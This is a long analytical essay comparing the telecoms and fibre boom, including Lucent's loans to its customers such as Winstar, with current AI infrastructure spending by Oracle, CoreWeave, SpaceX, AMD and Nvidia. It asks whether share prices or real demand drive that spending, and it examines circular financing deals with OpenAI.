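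People who doubted UUNet's claims about traffic growth mostly kept quiet. Some didn't want to embarrass a colleague in a small profession. Managers at one operator, Genuity, feared that contradicting UUNet would make their company look as if it was losing customers. The myth also helped anyone who wanted a bigger budget. The managers of AT&T's internet business had been telling customers that traffic grew tenfold each year, but at the end of 2000 Odlyzko persuaded them that it was only doubling. Their own traffic was growing about fourfold, so they were gaining on rivals. Many of them still seemed disappointed, partly because appearing to lose ground had been a good argument for more money.

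Carriers' share prices rested on a claim that came from the industry itself. Bankers and stock analysts had reason not to question it, since they earned fees by helping carriers raise funds. A high share price therefore gave a carrier no independent confirmation that the claim was true.

### Lucent's loans to its customers

AT&T floated Lucent, a supplier of telecoms equipment, on the stock market in 1996, and Lucent's shares rose from $6.38 to $71.25 by March 2000, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Lucent had to keep growing to sustain that price, so it catered to investors. The trade magazine Treasury & Risk (2002) reported that its sales staff dismissed warnings about customers' credit and offered loans so that revenue would keep rising at the pace Wall Street liked.

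Suppose Lucent lends a carrier $100 million to buy Lucent's equipment. Lucent records $100 million of revenue, provided it can reasonably expect repayment, and records the loan as an asset. No outside money has reached either company. If the carrier fails two years later, Lucent records the loss then, long after investors have rewarded the revenue growth.

By September 2000 Lucent had promised its customers $6.7 billion of credit, of which they had drawn only $1.3 billion, and had guaranteed up to $1.4 billion of their other debts. The accountant Redfield (2001), in *Lucent Technologies Research Report*, thought the credit and guarantee totals looked fine at first glance and rated the shares a strong buy. By September 2001 customers had drawn $3.0 billion, and Lucent had set aside $2.1 billion against those loans, according to its *Annual Report 2002* (2002). Over three financial years the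 company charged about $4 billion against profit for bad debts and customer loans.

Winstar was one of the borrowers. In October 1998 Lucent gave it a $2 billion credit line, and Winstar agreed to buy 65% of its equipment and services from Lucent in the first year and 70% after that. In May 2000 Winstar used money from its banks, bondholders and shareholders to repay the $1.2 billion it owed. Lucent opened a new $2 billion line at the same time, of which Winstar could owe no more than $1 billion at once. That December Lucent's competitor Siemens lent Winstar $200 million. Winstar asked to keep at least half, but Lucent threatened to stop lending and took $188.2 million of it. Winstar filed for bankruptcy on 18 April 2001.

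A bankruptcy court ordered Lucent to give the money back. Sloviter quotes the court's findings that Lucent had used Winstar to inflate its own revenue and had made Winstar buy equipment that in many cases it never needed. The American stock-market regulator, the SEC (2004), separately accused Lucent of wrongly recording about $1.15 billion of revenue in its 2000 financial year, including a $125 million software sale to Winstar. Lucent paid $25 million to settle, without admitting or denying the accusation.

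Winstar is an extreme case, and the disputed revenue was only about 3% of Lucent's total for the year. Lending to customers is ordinary business, and carriers often demanded it before they would consider a supplier's bid. But orders that the seller finances aren't independent evidence of demand. The same caution applies to AMD's and Nvidia's recent deals with OpenAI.

Lucent also paid with its shares. In May 2000 it agreed to buy Chromatis, an optical equipment maker, for about 78 million of them, then worth $4.5 billion. By January 2001 the same shares were worth about $1 billion. In *The stock market and innovative capability in the New Economy*, Carpenter, Lazonick and O'Sullivan (2003) argue that using their own stock in the boom left established equipment makers more exposed when the market fell.

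### What happened when prices fell

Lucent lost about 77% of its stock-market value in 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lucent Secures $6.5 Billion in New Financing*. Level 3 eventually lost more than 95%. Lucent's revenue fell by 26% in its 2001 financial year and 42% in the next, or 57% in total. The company estimated that American fixed-line carriers had cut capital expenditure by about 40%, and blamed scarce capital, bankrupt customers, too much capacity and a weak economy, though nobody has cleanly separated these causes.

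Odlyzko found, however, that total revenue from telephone and data services was still rising and that wireless was booming. The collapse hit the companies that sold equipment and those that had borrowed to buy it.

About 5% of the fibre in the ground was active in June 2001. By September 2002 the share was 2.7%, according to figures that Dreazen took from the research firm Telegeography, and in the mid-2000s about 85% was still unused. These shares overstate the waste, because carriers lay spare strands while they have a street dug up. Deseret News' *Is glut killing fiber-optic firms* also reported that some analysts thought most long-distance routes between big cities were filling up. Often the fibre lacked only the last stretch to the customer. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) described unused cable yards from the buildings it was meant to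 serve, because the carriers had run out of money to connect them.

The price of bandwidth fell by an average of 65% in each of two years, or about 88% in all. Buyers got the assets of failed carriers cheaply. Nortel, another equipment maker, had extended $150 million of credit to a carrier called NETtel, and the best bid for NETtel's assets after it failed was $21.4 million, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*. Level 3 survived with $500 million from a group led by Warren Buffett and started buying weaker rivals. Years later, Google and Netflix could stream video cheaply over the surplus capacity, as Mihaljevic notes. Much as in Caballero's model, the capital remained after the optimism faded, and the investors who had paid for it took the loss.

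### Signs to look for

The best sign that share prices are driving a boom is that building stops when funding does, even though customers are still buying. This happened to the new carriers. But the test is not conclusive, because the established carriers also cut back, and lenders may refuse money because they notice a glut before borrowers do.

A wrong demand figure is weaker evidence of managers' motives when everyone repeats it without checking, since honest managers can believe it. The claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days should have worried investors in 1998 because it came from a single source, which sold bandwidth. For AI, the equivalent check is to ask who pays for the computing, and whether their money came from the seller or the stock market.

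Idle assets prove that companies built too much, but not that share prices were the cause, because rivals racing each other would also leave dark fibre. They also tend to come to light late, and the counts of dark fibre here date from after prices had fallen. A fall in the share of existing capacity in use is an earlier warning. Odlyzko tracked the transatlantic link of SWITCH, the Swiss universities' network, where capacity grew by 165% a year between 1996 and early 2001 and traffic by only 88%. When SWITCH tripled the link in December 1998, traffic grew faster for a short time and then returned to its old rate of growth. This evidence was available to telecoms executives who called demand for bandwidth insatiable, and it counted against their claim.

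### How AI differs

The biggest buyers of AI infrastructure are richer than the telecoms companies were, as defenders of today's spending point out. Global Crossing lost $3.4 billion on revenue of $793 million in the last quarter of 2001, and none of the four hyperscalers is close to that position. But the difference has shrunk as the hyperscalers' free cash flow has fallen, and it never applied to builders such as CoreWeave.

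People who think demand drives AI spending also say that AI chips are busy, unlike the dark fibre of the telecoms boom, which sat unused. Cloud companies, including Microsoft, report that they can't get enough capacity. But the telecoms boom began with a shortage too. In 1997 equipment makers couldn't supply what the networks needed, which slowed traffic growth, and the rush of new capacity in 1997 and 1998 made the claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days look more believable. Full data centres are therefore good evidence of demand this year but much weaker evidence of demand in 2029.

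The third defence is signed contracts, such as those in Microsoft's backlog. But Winstar had signed contracts with Lucent and still went bankrupt, so the argument depends largely on the finances of a few AI developers.

Chips don't last long enough to be used when demand eventually catches up, as the fibre was, which would make a bust in AI worse. They are also specialised, so a failed owner would have few buyers. In the model in *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, this leads to fire sales in a bust, with losses that grow with the sector's debt. The short life of chips would help the surviving companies, however. If a quarter of the chips wear out each year, half of any surplus is gone in about two and a half years, so prices could recover sooner than bandwidth prices did. But that would also leave less surplus capacity for new companies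 to use, as Netflix used surplus bandwidth.

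## Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX: builders that need outside money

Most of the big AI builders are very different from Winstar, which had little income and relied on bonds, bank loans and new shares. Three are a bit more like it. Oracle sells database software and rents out computing. Almost all of CoreWeave's business is renting out Nvidia's AI chips. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, took over the AI developer xAI in early 2026. All three spend more than they earn, so they need investors and lenders in a way that Microsoft doesn't. Baker and colleagues found that investment follows the stock market most closely at companies that depend on selling shares to fund it, so share prices are more likely to drive AI spending at these three than at the other big builders.

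### Oracle had the orders before the share price

On 9 September 2025 Oracle announced a backlog of $455 billion, up from $138 billion three months earlier. Its shares rose 36% the next day. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years. If Oracle counted the whole contract, OpenAI made up two thirds of the backlog and nearly all of the increase.

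The jump in Oracle's share price can't have caused the contracts, because Oracle had already signed them. In June its chief executive, Safra Catz, had told analysts that Oracle was still turning customers away, or putting them off, because it couldn't supply them all. The jump can't have caused the first increase in Oracle's building plans either, because Oracle raised its capex forecast for the financial year to May 2026 from $25 billion to $35 billion on the evening it announced the backlog, before investors had a chance to react.

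Oracle raised the forecast a second time in December 2025, to $50 billion. By then its shares had lost about a third of their value since the day of the jump, and they fell another 11% the day after this announcement. Managers who invested to please the stock market would have had strong reason to stop.

The share price could also have mattered in a subtler way, which the timing can't rule out. Investors cheered the backlog itself in September, and that gives a manager who wants a high share price a reason to sign the biggest contract on offer without asking too hard whether the customer can pay. OpenAI's contract works out at about $60 billion a year. OpenAI was then on track to take in about $20 billion a year, according to Axios' *What Wall Street needs to regain its AI confidence*. But Oracle had an ordinary business reason to sign, since it was far smaller in cloud computing than Amazon,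 Microsoft or Google and wanted to catch up. Nothing public shows that its managers were thinking about the share price.

So Oracle built because it had signed contracts. In the year to May 2025 its operations brought in about $21 billion and it spent all of that on capex, so a $50 billion plan needed outside money. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds two weeks after the share jump. In February 2026 it said it would raise another $45 billion to $50 billion during the year, about half by borrowing and half by selling shares and convertible securities, including up to $20 billion of ordinary shares sold gradually at the market price.

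That price had halved since September, so Oracle was selling at a bad moment. Raising $20 billion takes 61 million new shares at $328, where the stock closed on the day of the jump, and 121 million at about $165, the price when Oracle announced the plan. Oracle already had about 2.9 billion shares, so the new buyers would get about 4% of the company instead of 2%. That is worse for existing shareholders, but not bad enough to make a company abandon hundreds of billions of dollars in orders.

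Lenders became more worried about Oracle. A bondholder can buy a credit default swap, a kind of insurance that pays out if the borrower fails to repay. By early December 2025, insuring Oracle's debt this way cost about 1.3% of the insured amount a year, the most since 2009.

Oracle's orders kept growing as its shares fell. Its backlog had reached $664 billion by the end of August 2026 (Thoelcke, 2026, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*). In the quarter that ended that month, Oracle signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts, kept 97.9% of its AI chips in use and renewed expiring contracts at prices 20% higher. By 12 November, its shares were down 34.4% for the year and about 60% below their close on the day of the jump. Investors had also worried about the cost of its AI plans in June, after results that beat expectations (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle's AI investments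 spook investors despite impressive earnings and revenue beats*). By October, lenders were also becoming more cautious about Oracle, according to the investor and newsletter writer Parekh (2026, *AI*).

For more than a year, Oracle's share price and its orders moved in opposite directions, and its building plans followed the orders. This is about the cleanest test the AI boom has offered, and it counts against the share-price explanation. The main reservation is that, as Axios points out, a backlog can shrink if customers cancel or renegotiate, or if Oracle delivers too slowly. Bloomberg reported that Oracle had delayed some of the data centres it was building for OpenAI because labour and materials were short, which Oracle denied.

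Oracle also found a way to rely less on investors. In March 2026 it said that customers in most of its new large AI contracts would either pay in advance or buy the chips themselves and supply them to Oracle. Customers still have to find the money, and if they buy the chips, the spending appears in their accounts instead of Oracle's. The question is then whether the customer relied on a high share price to fund it.

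### How CoreWeave borrows against chips

Oracle could sell ordinary bonds because it had a large, long-established software business. CoreWeave had no comparable business, so it grew by borrowing against its chips and customer contracts.

A CoreWeave customer signs a contract, usually for several years, that requires it to pay whether or not it uses the computing. CoreWeave then puts the contract and the chips into a separate subsidiary, which borrows against them. The lenders have first claim on the customer's payments and can take the chips if the payments stop. CoreWeave gets what is left over.

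Many young neoclouds get stuck trying to win their first contract, according to the investment firm Contrary Research. Customers want to see the chips running before they sign, the neocloud can't buy chips without a loan, and lenders won't lend without a signed contract. The companies that get past this are mostly those that sign a strong customer early.

Some invented numbers show why the interest rate matters so much. Suppose that a batch of chips costs $4 billion, and a customer agrees to pay $1.5 billion a year for five years. Electricity, rent and staff take $0.4 billion a year, which leaves $1.1 billion. Lenders put up $3.2 billion of the cost and CoreWeave finds the other $0.8 billion. If the loan costs 7.25% a year and CoreWeave repays it in five equal instalments, each instalment is

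3.2 × 0.0725 / (1 − 1.0725⁻⁵) ≈ $0.79 billion

CoreWeave keeps about $0.31 billion a year, or nearly $1.6 billion over the five years, on the $0.8 billion it put in. If the loan's interest rate is 15% instead, the instalment rises to $0.95 billion and CoreWeave gets back only about $0.7 billion in total. It then loses money unless somebody still wants the chips after five years. The customer, price and contract are the same in both cases, so expensive borrowing can stop a project that has a willing buyer.

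CoreWeave can usually avoid paying 15% on its large loans because the lenders rely mostly on the customer's ability to pay. In November 2026 it was planning such a loan and expected it to get an investment-grade rating, meaning that a rating agency thinks default is unlikely. Early talks pointed to an interest rate of 7% to 7.5%, about half the yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds at the time, according to Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*.

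The other $0.8 billion is harder to raise. CoreWeave has to get it from its own unsecured bonds, new shares or customers who pay early. The company expects to spend $37 billion to $39 billion in a year, and a fifth of that is more than $7 billion. A neocloud's standing with investors matters most for this part of the money.

The asset manager PIMCO favours loans with claims on hard assets, because they give the lender some protection as the technology changes. That protection depends on the market for used chips, which has not yet been through a bust. The market is strong for now. Thoelcke reported that the prices CoreWeave charges for two older generations of Nvidia chips rose by 30% to 50% in one quarter of 2026.

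### CoreWeave's October

CoreWeave first sold shares to the public in March 2025 at $40 each, and Nvidia had to support the sale. The shares peaked more than 360% above that price. By mid-October 2026 they had fallen about 67% from the peak, to around $60, according to the Chinese financial reporter 鲍 in *“股债双杀”的CoreWeave*.

CoreWeave's worst week ended on Friday 16 October, when its shares had lost 25% in five trading days. On the Wednesday alone, the shares fell about 15.5% and the company's bonds fell far enough for their yield to pass 15%. (The yield is the yearly return to someone who buys the bond at today's price, so it rises when the price falls.) 鲍 notes that CoreWeave had sold one of these bonds at a yield of 9.675%.

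Insuring CoreWeave's debt now cost more than 10% of the insured amount a year, according to KSL's *CoreWeave shares, bonds headed for steep weekly losses*. A rough conversion shows how alarming that is. If bondholders would recover 40% of their money in a default, insurance at 10% a year makes sense when the yearly risk of default is about 0.10 / 0.60, or 17%. Over five years that comes to

1 − e^(−0.167 × 5) ≈ 57%

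Bao gives a market estimate of more than 60%. Both numbers overstate the real danger, because sellers of insurance charge extra to take a risk that others fear. But they do show what CoreWeave would have had to offer to sell new unsecured bonds that week.

The fall in the share price probably didn't cause the rise in the yield. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, couldn't find a clear trigger, but they point to an unexpectedly high inflation figure that morning, which briefly pushed the yield on ten-year US government bonds above 5.30%. Rising interest rates hurt a company with about $47 billion of debt more than most, so its shareholders and bondholders would both have noticed. The shares and bonds also moved in opposite directions on Thursday of that week, when the shares rebounded by 5.9% while the yield on one CoreWeave bond briefly went above 16%.

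Lenders had already begun to pull back before October. New AI-related borrowing worldwide fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh. By mid-October the Australian data-centre operator Firmus had also postponed its stock-market listing. In the week that CoreWeave's shares and bonds slumped, the AI cloud start-up Volta Infrastructure had to accept a yield above 11% on a $5 billion loan, matching the highest rate on any AI infrastructure financing so far. Bonds from several other data-centre firms fell that week to their lowest prices since they were sold.

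What matters for the argument is what CoreWeave did next.

| Date | CoreWeave's shares | New outside money | Capex plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Falling steeply | – | 2025 plan cut from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion |
| Early 2026 | Slump in February over the size of the spending plan | Nvidia buys $2 billion of shares | 2026 plan set at $30–35 billion |
| Mid-October 2026 | Down 25% in a week | Unsecured bonds yield 15–16% | No change |
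| 10 November 2026 | Up 30.8% in the week to 12 November | No new unsecured debt "at current yields"; contract-backed loan at 7–7.5% | 2026 plan now $37–39 billion |
| 7 December 2026 | Falling with other neoclouds | The trading firm Jane Street to buy $3 billion of shares | – |

CoreWeave's cutback, in the first row, was probably not a response to its falling share price. According to Fortune (2025), the company said that a developer was late in finishing a data centre, and it promised at the same time to more than double its spending in 2026. It kept that promise. *The Neocloud Trojan Horse*, from the newsletter MBI Deep Dives, gives the spending range CoreWeave first planned for 2026, and by November the company was aiming above the top of that range.

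CoreWeave raised its spending plan after its shares had lost two thirds of their peak value, whereas firms that depend on equity are expected to cut spending when their shares fall. But the November figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because by then CoreWeave had already spent or committed most of its 2026 budget.

Nitin Agrawal, CoreWeave's finance chief, told analysts that the company would not sell more unsecured debt at current yields through 2027, and that new borrowing by the parent company would total less than $5 billion over that time. Instead, CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in advance payments from customers, and it had set up a programme to sell up to 35 million new shares. At $60 a share, that would raise $2.1 billion. At the peak price, about three times as high, it would have raised more than $6 billion. The fall in the share price has therefore cost CoreWeave perhaps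 $4 billion on this programme, or about a tenth of a year's capex. That will hurt a company whose quarterly interest bill ($846 million) is four times its operating income ($207 million), but access to the bond market and customers' willingness to pay early matter more to how much CoreWeave builds.

Customers do seem willing to buy. CoreWeave (2025) reported that its backlog had almost doubled to just over $55 billion in September 2025. It reached $104 billion in June 2026 and $132.5 billion at the end of September. Chief executive Michael Intrator said in November that the company was "largely sold out through 2027", but a chief executive trying to sell shares has an incentive to say so. Rental prices are harder to manipulate, and Fortune (2026) reported that those for the newest chips were at record highs by August.

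Some of the money behind these orders comes from Nvidia, which profits from them. Nvidia is both CoreWeave's supplier and a large shareholder, and in August it announced a plan to raise $500 billion for AI infrastructure with four big investment firms, including Apollo and BlackRock. As with Lucent's loans to its customers, this makes the orders weaker evidence of demand, a risk that PIMCO raises too. Nvidia's money also makes it harder to test whether share prices drive spending. If Nvidia invests when others pull out, a neocloud can keep building after its share price falls, and the price will seem not to have mattered.

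### SpaceX and the value of rockets

SpaceX expects to spend up to $88 billion on capex in 2026, and its free cash flow was negative in the third quarter, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Part of that capex is for rockets and satellites rather than AI, though SpaceX now also has xAI's data centres to fill with chips.

SpaceX held its initial public offering in 2026. Press reports that spring said it planned to raise about $75 billion at a valuation of about $1.75 trillion. That would be by far the largest initial public offering in history, but it would still not cover the top of SpaceX's capex range for the year.

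Of the three companies, SpaceX best fits the idea that high share prices make building cheap to fund. At a valuation of $1.75 trillion, raising $75 billion means giving up about 4% of the company. At a quarter of that valuation it would mean giving up 17%, and Musk might well have settled for less money. On its own, xAI was a young, loss-making AI developer that would have had to persuade investors to pay for its data centres. Since the merger, it can draw on income from SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet service and on money from investors who want a share in the rocket business. If those investors are too optimistic about rockets, some of the excess money they put in can end up paying for chips.

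xAI had been building data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, since 2024, when it was a private company with no quoted share price, so the listing didn't necessarily cause the building. Musk was an early and outspoken believer in building at enormous scale, and a private company can act on its founder's beliefs for as long as its backers keep funding it. The listing made a larger version of the plan affordable.

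Nobody can yet tell whether SpaceX cuts spending when its shares fall, because it has been public too briefly and the only full-year plan it has given is for a year that is nearly over. The 2027 guidance will be the first real evidence, particularly if the shares do badly before SpaceX publishes it.

The latest plans of Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX total about $175 billion a year, using Oracle's figure for the year to May 2026 in place of a calendar-year figure. That is about a fifth of the total planned by these three and the four hyperscalers. Smaller neoclouds add to this (Nebius, the next largest, planned $16 billion to $20 billion), but even if share prices explained all of these firms' spending, the other explanations would still have to account for most of the boom.

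### The cut to neocloud forecasts

On 7 December 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of neocloud spending for 2027 to 2030 by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $754.8 billion, according to the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) in *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成 AI資料中心擴建腳步放緩*. The yearly average fell from about $318 billion to $189 billion. Shares in neoclouds fell the same day.

The analysts cut their forecasts for the richer firms much less. They lowered forecast data-centre spending by 11% for Microsoft and 2% for Amazon, partly because they expect tighter rules on data centres after the November midterm elections in the US. Smaller cuts for richer firms are what the funding explanation predicts when raising money becomes more expensive.

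The analysts' reasons also fit, though not perfectly. Vasu Kasibhotla of Bloomberg Intelligence said that trouble raising money and delivering capacity would hold neoclouds back until 2030. The analysts also cited high government bond yields, a weaker market for risky debt, permits, late construction and, according to the Chinese finance site 中财网's *AI资本支出预期大幅下调 新云股集体承压* (2026), power shortages. A neocloud that can't get a grid connection will build less regardless of its share price. Nobody outside Bloomberg Intelligence can say how much of the 40% comes from each cause.

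The forecasts are also analysts' opinions, which had moved the other way a few months before. Between August 2025 and February 2026, analysts' forecasts of 2027 spending by the 14 largest listed data-centre developers rose 56%, according to the energy research firm BloombergNEF. Mandeep Singh, who also works at Bloomberg Intelligence, said conditions had favoured rapid expansion until the middle of 2026, with demand speeding up, developers signing power and customer contracts early, and lenders eager. Almost all of those conditions, he said, had since got worse. Singh lists demand first, so the cut isn't purely about funding.

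CoreWeave announced a $3 billion investment from Jane Street on the day the forecast came out. Jane Street, which had already invested $1 billion in April, was paying far less per share than it would have at the peak. CoreWeave accepted because it had $132.5 billion of computing to deliver. A neocloud with fewer orders might have waited for a better price or failed to find a buyer. Most likely, the squeeze will leave the neoclouds with the best contracts still building, on worse terms for their shareholders, while the rest cancel projects that would have found customers in an easier year. Some of those customers will turn to Amazon or Microsoft, which would move part of the lost spending to companies that can pay for it themselves.

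## AMD's and Nvidia's deals with OpenAI

CoreWeave sells shares and spends the cash on chips. In October 2025 the chip maker AMD instead offered shares directly to a customer, OpenAI, which could receive up to 160 million of them as a reward for buying AMD's chips. Two weeks earlier Nvidia, the market leader, had proposed investing up to $100 billion in OpenAI. The two deals work differently, though commentators usually group them together. AMD pays in its own shares, so its share price affects the net cost of OpenAI's chips. Nvidia pays with cash and guarantees, which would still be worth a lot to OpenAI if Nvidia's share price were low.

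### What AMD promised

AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. It covers 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, or $1.6 million in total. OpenAI earns the shares in instalments as it buys chips, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025). The chips are measured by the electricity they draw, in gigawatts, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI earns the first instalment once AMD has delivered one gigawatt of chips and the last when purchases reach six. Cloud companies can buy the chips on OpenAI's behalf.

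To earn each instalment of AMD shares, OpenAI must buy chips and meet technical and commercial conditions, and AMD's share price must reach a target. The last target is $600. AMD's shares were worth about $165 each before the deal, based on RTÉ's figures of 1.62 billion shares and a market value of $267 billion. AMD blacked out the details in its filing, so outsiders don't know how many shares come with each gigawatt or what the earlier price targets are. OpenAI loses any shares it hasn't earned by 5 October 2030.

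OpenAI made a binding commitment to buy only the first gigawatt of the announced six-gigawatt order. AMD described the warrant as a "material inducement" to sign, and the two companies agreed to treat it as a sales discount for tax purposes.

### What the warrant is worth

AMD hasn't published what OpenAI will pay for the chips. In February 2026 it signed a similar six-gigawatt deal with Meta, and its finance chief, Jean Hu, told analysts to expect revenue of "significant double digit billions of dollars per gigawatt", according to a call transcript from AMD (2026). At the table's assumed prices of $20 billion and $30 billion per gigawatt, six gigawatts would cost $120 billion or $180 billion. The November 2026 share price comes from FinancialContent's *AMD (NASDAQ:AMD) surprises with Q3 sales, stock soars* (2026).

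| AMD share price | Value of 160 million shares | Share of a $120 billion bill | Share of a $180 billion bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $165 (before the deal) | $26 billion | 22% | 15% |
| $204 (close on the day AMD announced it) | $33 billion | 27% | 18% |
| $484 (3 November 2026) | $77 billion | 65% | 43% |
| $600 (final target) | $96 billion | 80% | 53% |

OpenAI can get the full amount only in the bottom row, because it can't earn the last instalment until AMD's share price reaches $600. But the table shows how the discount grows with the share price. Each $10 rise is worth up to $1.6 billion to OpenAI, although it buys the same chips.

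The shares don't help OpenAI pay up front, because it receives them only after somebody has bought the chips. It can then sell the shares, though selling 160 million of them would probably push the price down.

AMD spends no cash on this discount. The warrants reduce its official profit but not its free cash flow or the adjusted profit it also reports, according to the Chinese finance site East Money's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). AMD's other shareholders bear the cost, because they would own 91% of the company instead of all of it.

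The warrant could make this an expensive way to sell chips. AMD's gross margin, the share of each sale left after the cost of making the product, was 56% in the third quarter of 2026. At that margin, a $120 billion order would bring in $67 billion of gross profit, but at $600 a share the warrant would be worth $96 billion. On a $180 billion order, the gross profit and the warrant's value would be about equal. The other shareholders would still be far better off, since their shares would have gained about $700 billion, but OpenAI's order alone couldn't justify that gain. The deal makes sense for them mainly if it helps AMD win other customers.

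AMD's deal with OpenAI seems to have attracted other customers, although AMD paid for some of them too. Meta received a warrant for another 160 million shares on nearly the same terms, Boardroom Alpha reports. AMD also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in the AI developer Anthropic, which is taking two gigawatts of its chips (James, 2026, *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*). Meta has plenty of cash, so AMD can't have offered it shares because Meta was short of money. The warrants look more like a small challenger's way of winning customers from Nvidia.

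### The share price rose long before the chips arrived

AMD's shares rose about 24% on the day of the announcement, adding roughly $63 billion to its market value. The one gigawatt OpenAI had to buy would bring AMD perhaps $11 billion to $17 billion of gross profit, so investors were paying for the other five gigawatts, or for customers AMD hadn't signed yet. The jump also added about $6 billion to the potential value of OpenAI's warrant, which made the order cheaper for OpenAI.

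Investors were not necessarily wrong. AMD's shares had nearly tripled from their pre-deal price by November 2026, and the company expects its sales to grow by more than 80% in 2027.

Still, OpenAI probably hadn't earned any AMD shares by the end of September 2026. AMD started shipping the new chips in volume only that quarter, and OpenAI was one of several customers that had just switched on their first racks, according to Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*. AMD's whole data-centre business, including ordinary server processors, sold $8.5 billion in the quarter, while one gigawatt of chips would cost at least $10 billion, based on Hu's "double digit billions".

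AMD and its customers plan about three gigawatts in 2027. OpenAI has also begun to rent AMD chips from TensorWave, a neocloud that will supply 457 megawatts for six years, according to Dina's *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity* (2026). That is about 8% of the six gigawatts in OpenAI's plan with AMD, though the companies haven't disclosed whether it counts towards that total. TensorWave has only 35 megawatts running today, according to Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026).

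If AMD's shares fell far and stayed low, OpenAI would lose the discount on the later gigawatts, which it doesn't have to buy. It might buy them anyway because it needs the computing power, or get the same computing power from Nvidia. So AMD could lose a large order because of its lower share price, while total spending on AI fell by much less.

### Nvidia's $100 billion that never arrived

Nvidia's September 2025 plan was a letter of intent, a statement of what two companies hope to agree on. OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as each gigawatt came into use. If those systems also cost $30 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia would have been funding up to a third of its own sales to OpenAI under the plan. Nvidia's shares rose about 4% on the day the plan was announced, adding more than $100 billion to its market value.

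In December Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the company still hadn't signed a final agreement with OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). Two months later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the $100 billion "was never a commitment" (Fortune, 2026). The companies then dropped the plan, and Nvidia agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI's shares instead, according to eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026).

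In August 2026 Nvidia guaranteed the cost of the land, power and buildings for a 4.25-gigawatt site in Ohio, according to Jon Peddie Research. SB Energy is developing the site, which OpenAI will lease for 20 years and fill almost entirely with Nvidia equipment. The guarantee is worth $105 billion. Nvidia will pay only if the guarantee is called, but it should let SB Energy borrow on much better terms than OpenAI's own credit would allow.

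Early reports of this deal also gave much higher figures. The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI* has the earlier figure in its title, and Francis (2026), in *Is there an AI bubble?*, traces the guarantee back to reports of $600 billion in July. Adding up AI deals from headlines gives a total that is far too large.

Nvidia has funded many customers besides OpenAI. In the nine months to 25 October 2026 it spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares, up from $4.95 billion a year earlier, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*. Its commitments to neoclouds came to another $32 billion, and its guarantees, including the Ohio site, came to $118 billion. Uberti, Mollica and Galkina (2026), in *Nvidia Is the Central Bank to AI’s Circular Economy*, counted at least 293 Nvidia deals since 2023. They valued its stakes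 in eight listed companies, mostly its customers, at more than $48 billion. These stakes include 10% of CoreWeave.

### Following one dollar

Circular financing means that a supplier or cloud company funds a customer, which then spends the money on the funder's products. Suppose Nvidia pays OpenAI $1 for new shares, and OpenAI spends it on computing from a cloud company. The cloud company spends 60 cents on Nvidia's chips and 40 cents on buildings, power and staff. This split is invented, since the real one varies by contract. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so those chips cost it about 15 cents to make.

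Nvidia has now paid $1 for OpenAI shares and got 45 cents back after the cost of the chips. It doesn't record the $1 as an expense, because the shares are an asset. Its accounts show 60 cents of new sales and, after tax at about 15%, 38 cents of new profit.

In mid-November 2026 Nvidia was worth $3.7 trillion, about 14 times its annualised latest quarterly profit. If investors value the new profit at the same multiple, Nvidia's market value rises by about $5.40. If they realise that the sale will happen only once, it should rise by 38 cents. OpenAI has raised money, and the cloud company has a contract to show its lenders. All three companies look healthier, although nobody else has bought anything yet.

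Nvidia's investment in OpenAI created demand if no other investor would have bought the same shares on the same terms, because OpenAI would not have placed the order without it. Otherwise, OpenAI would have bought the same computing with another investor's money.

### Do the deals manufacture demand?

Critics say that the deals create demand for the chipmakers' own products, and that the resulting sales then lift everybody's shares. James Kisner of Water Tower Research told Osmonbekov that a real cynic could accuse Nvidia of "just generating their own demand", and that markets reward it for spending this way. In *This is the problem with the circular AI economy* (2026), Rana Foroohar of the Financial Times likens Nvidia's financing to a Jenga tower. Huang said in Nvidia's August 2026 results that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout" (Nvidia, 2026). That lab was presumably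 OpenAI, to which Nvidia was then about to offer $100 billion.

Defenders reply that suppliers have always financed their customers. Aircraft and car makers have done so, and Nvidia has a better reason than most. A chip that it sells for $1 costs about 25 cents to make, so if it lends a customer the full price and gets back only 30 cents, it still makes money. AMD would need to get back about 44 cents to break even. A supplier with margins like Nvidia's can therefore profit from customers who never repay most of what they owe, which gives it a reason to lend to them whether or not it cares about its share price. But an order that is profitable for the supplier even if the customer defaults isn't good evidence that the customer can afford it.

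This calculation works only if Nvidia has chips to spare. While chips are scarce, Nvidia could sell any chip bought with its money to someone else for cash. Scarcity also weakens the critics' argument, because a company that can sell everything it makes doesn't need to invent demand. Huang said Nvidia wants its chips to run all the leading AI models (Fortune, 2025), which sounds plausible given that AMD is giving shares to the same customers. Nvidia may also want to lock in orders for 2028 and later, when chips may no longer be scarce, and the 20-year Ohio leases would do that.

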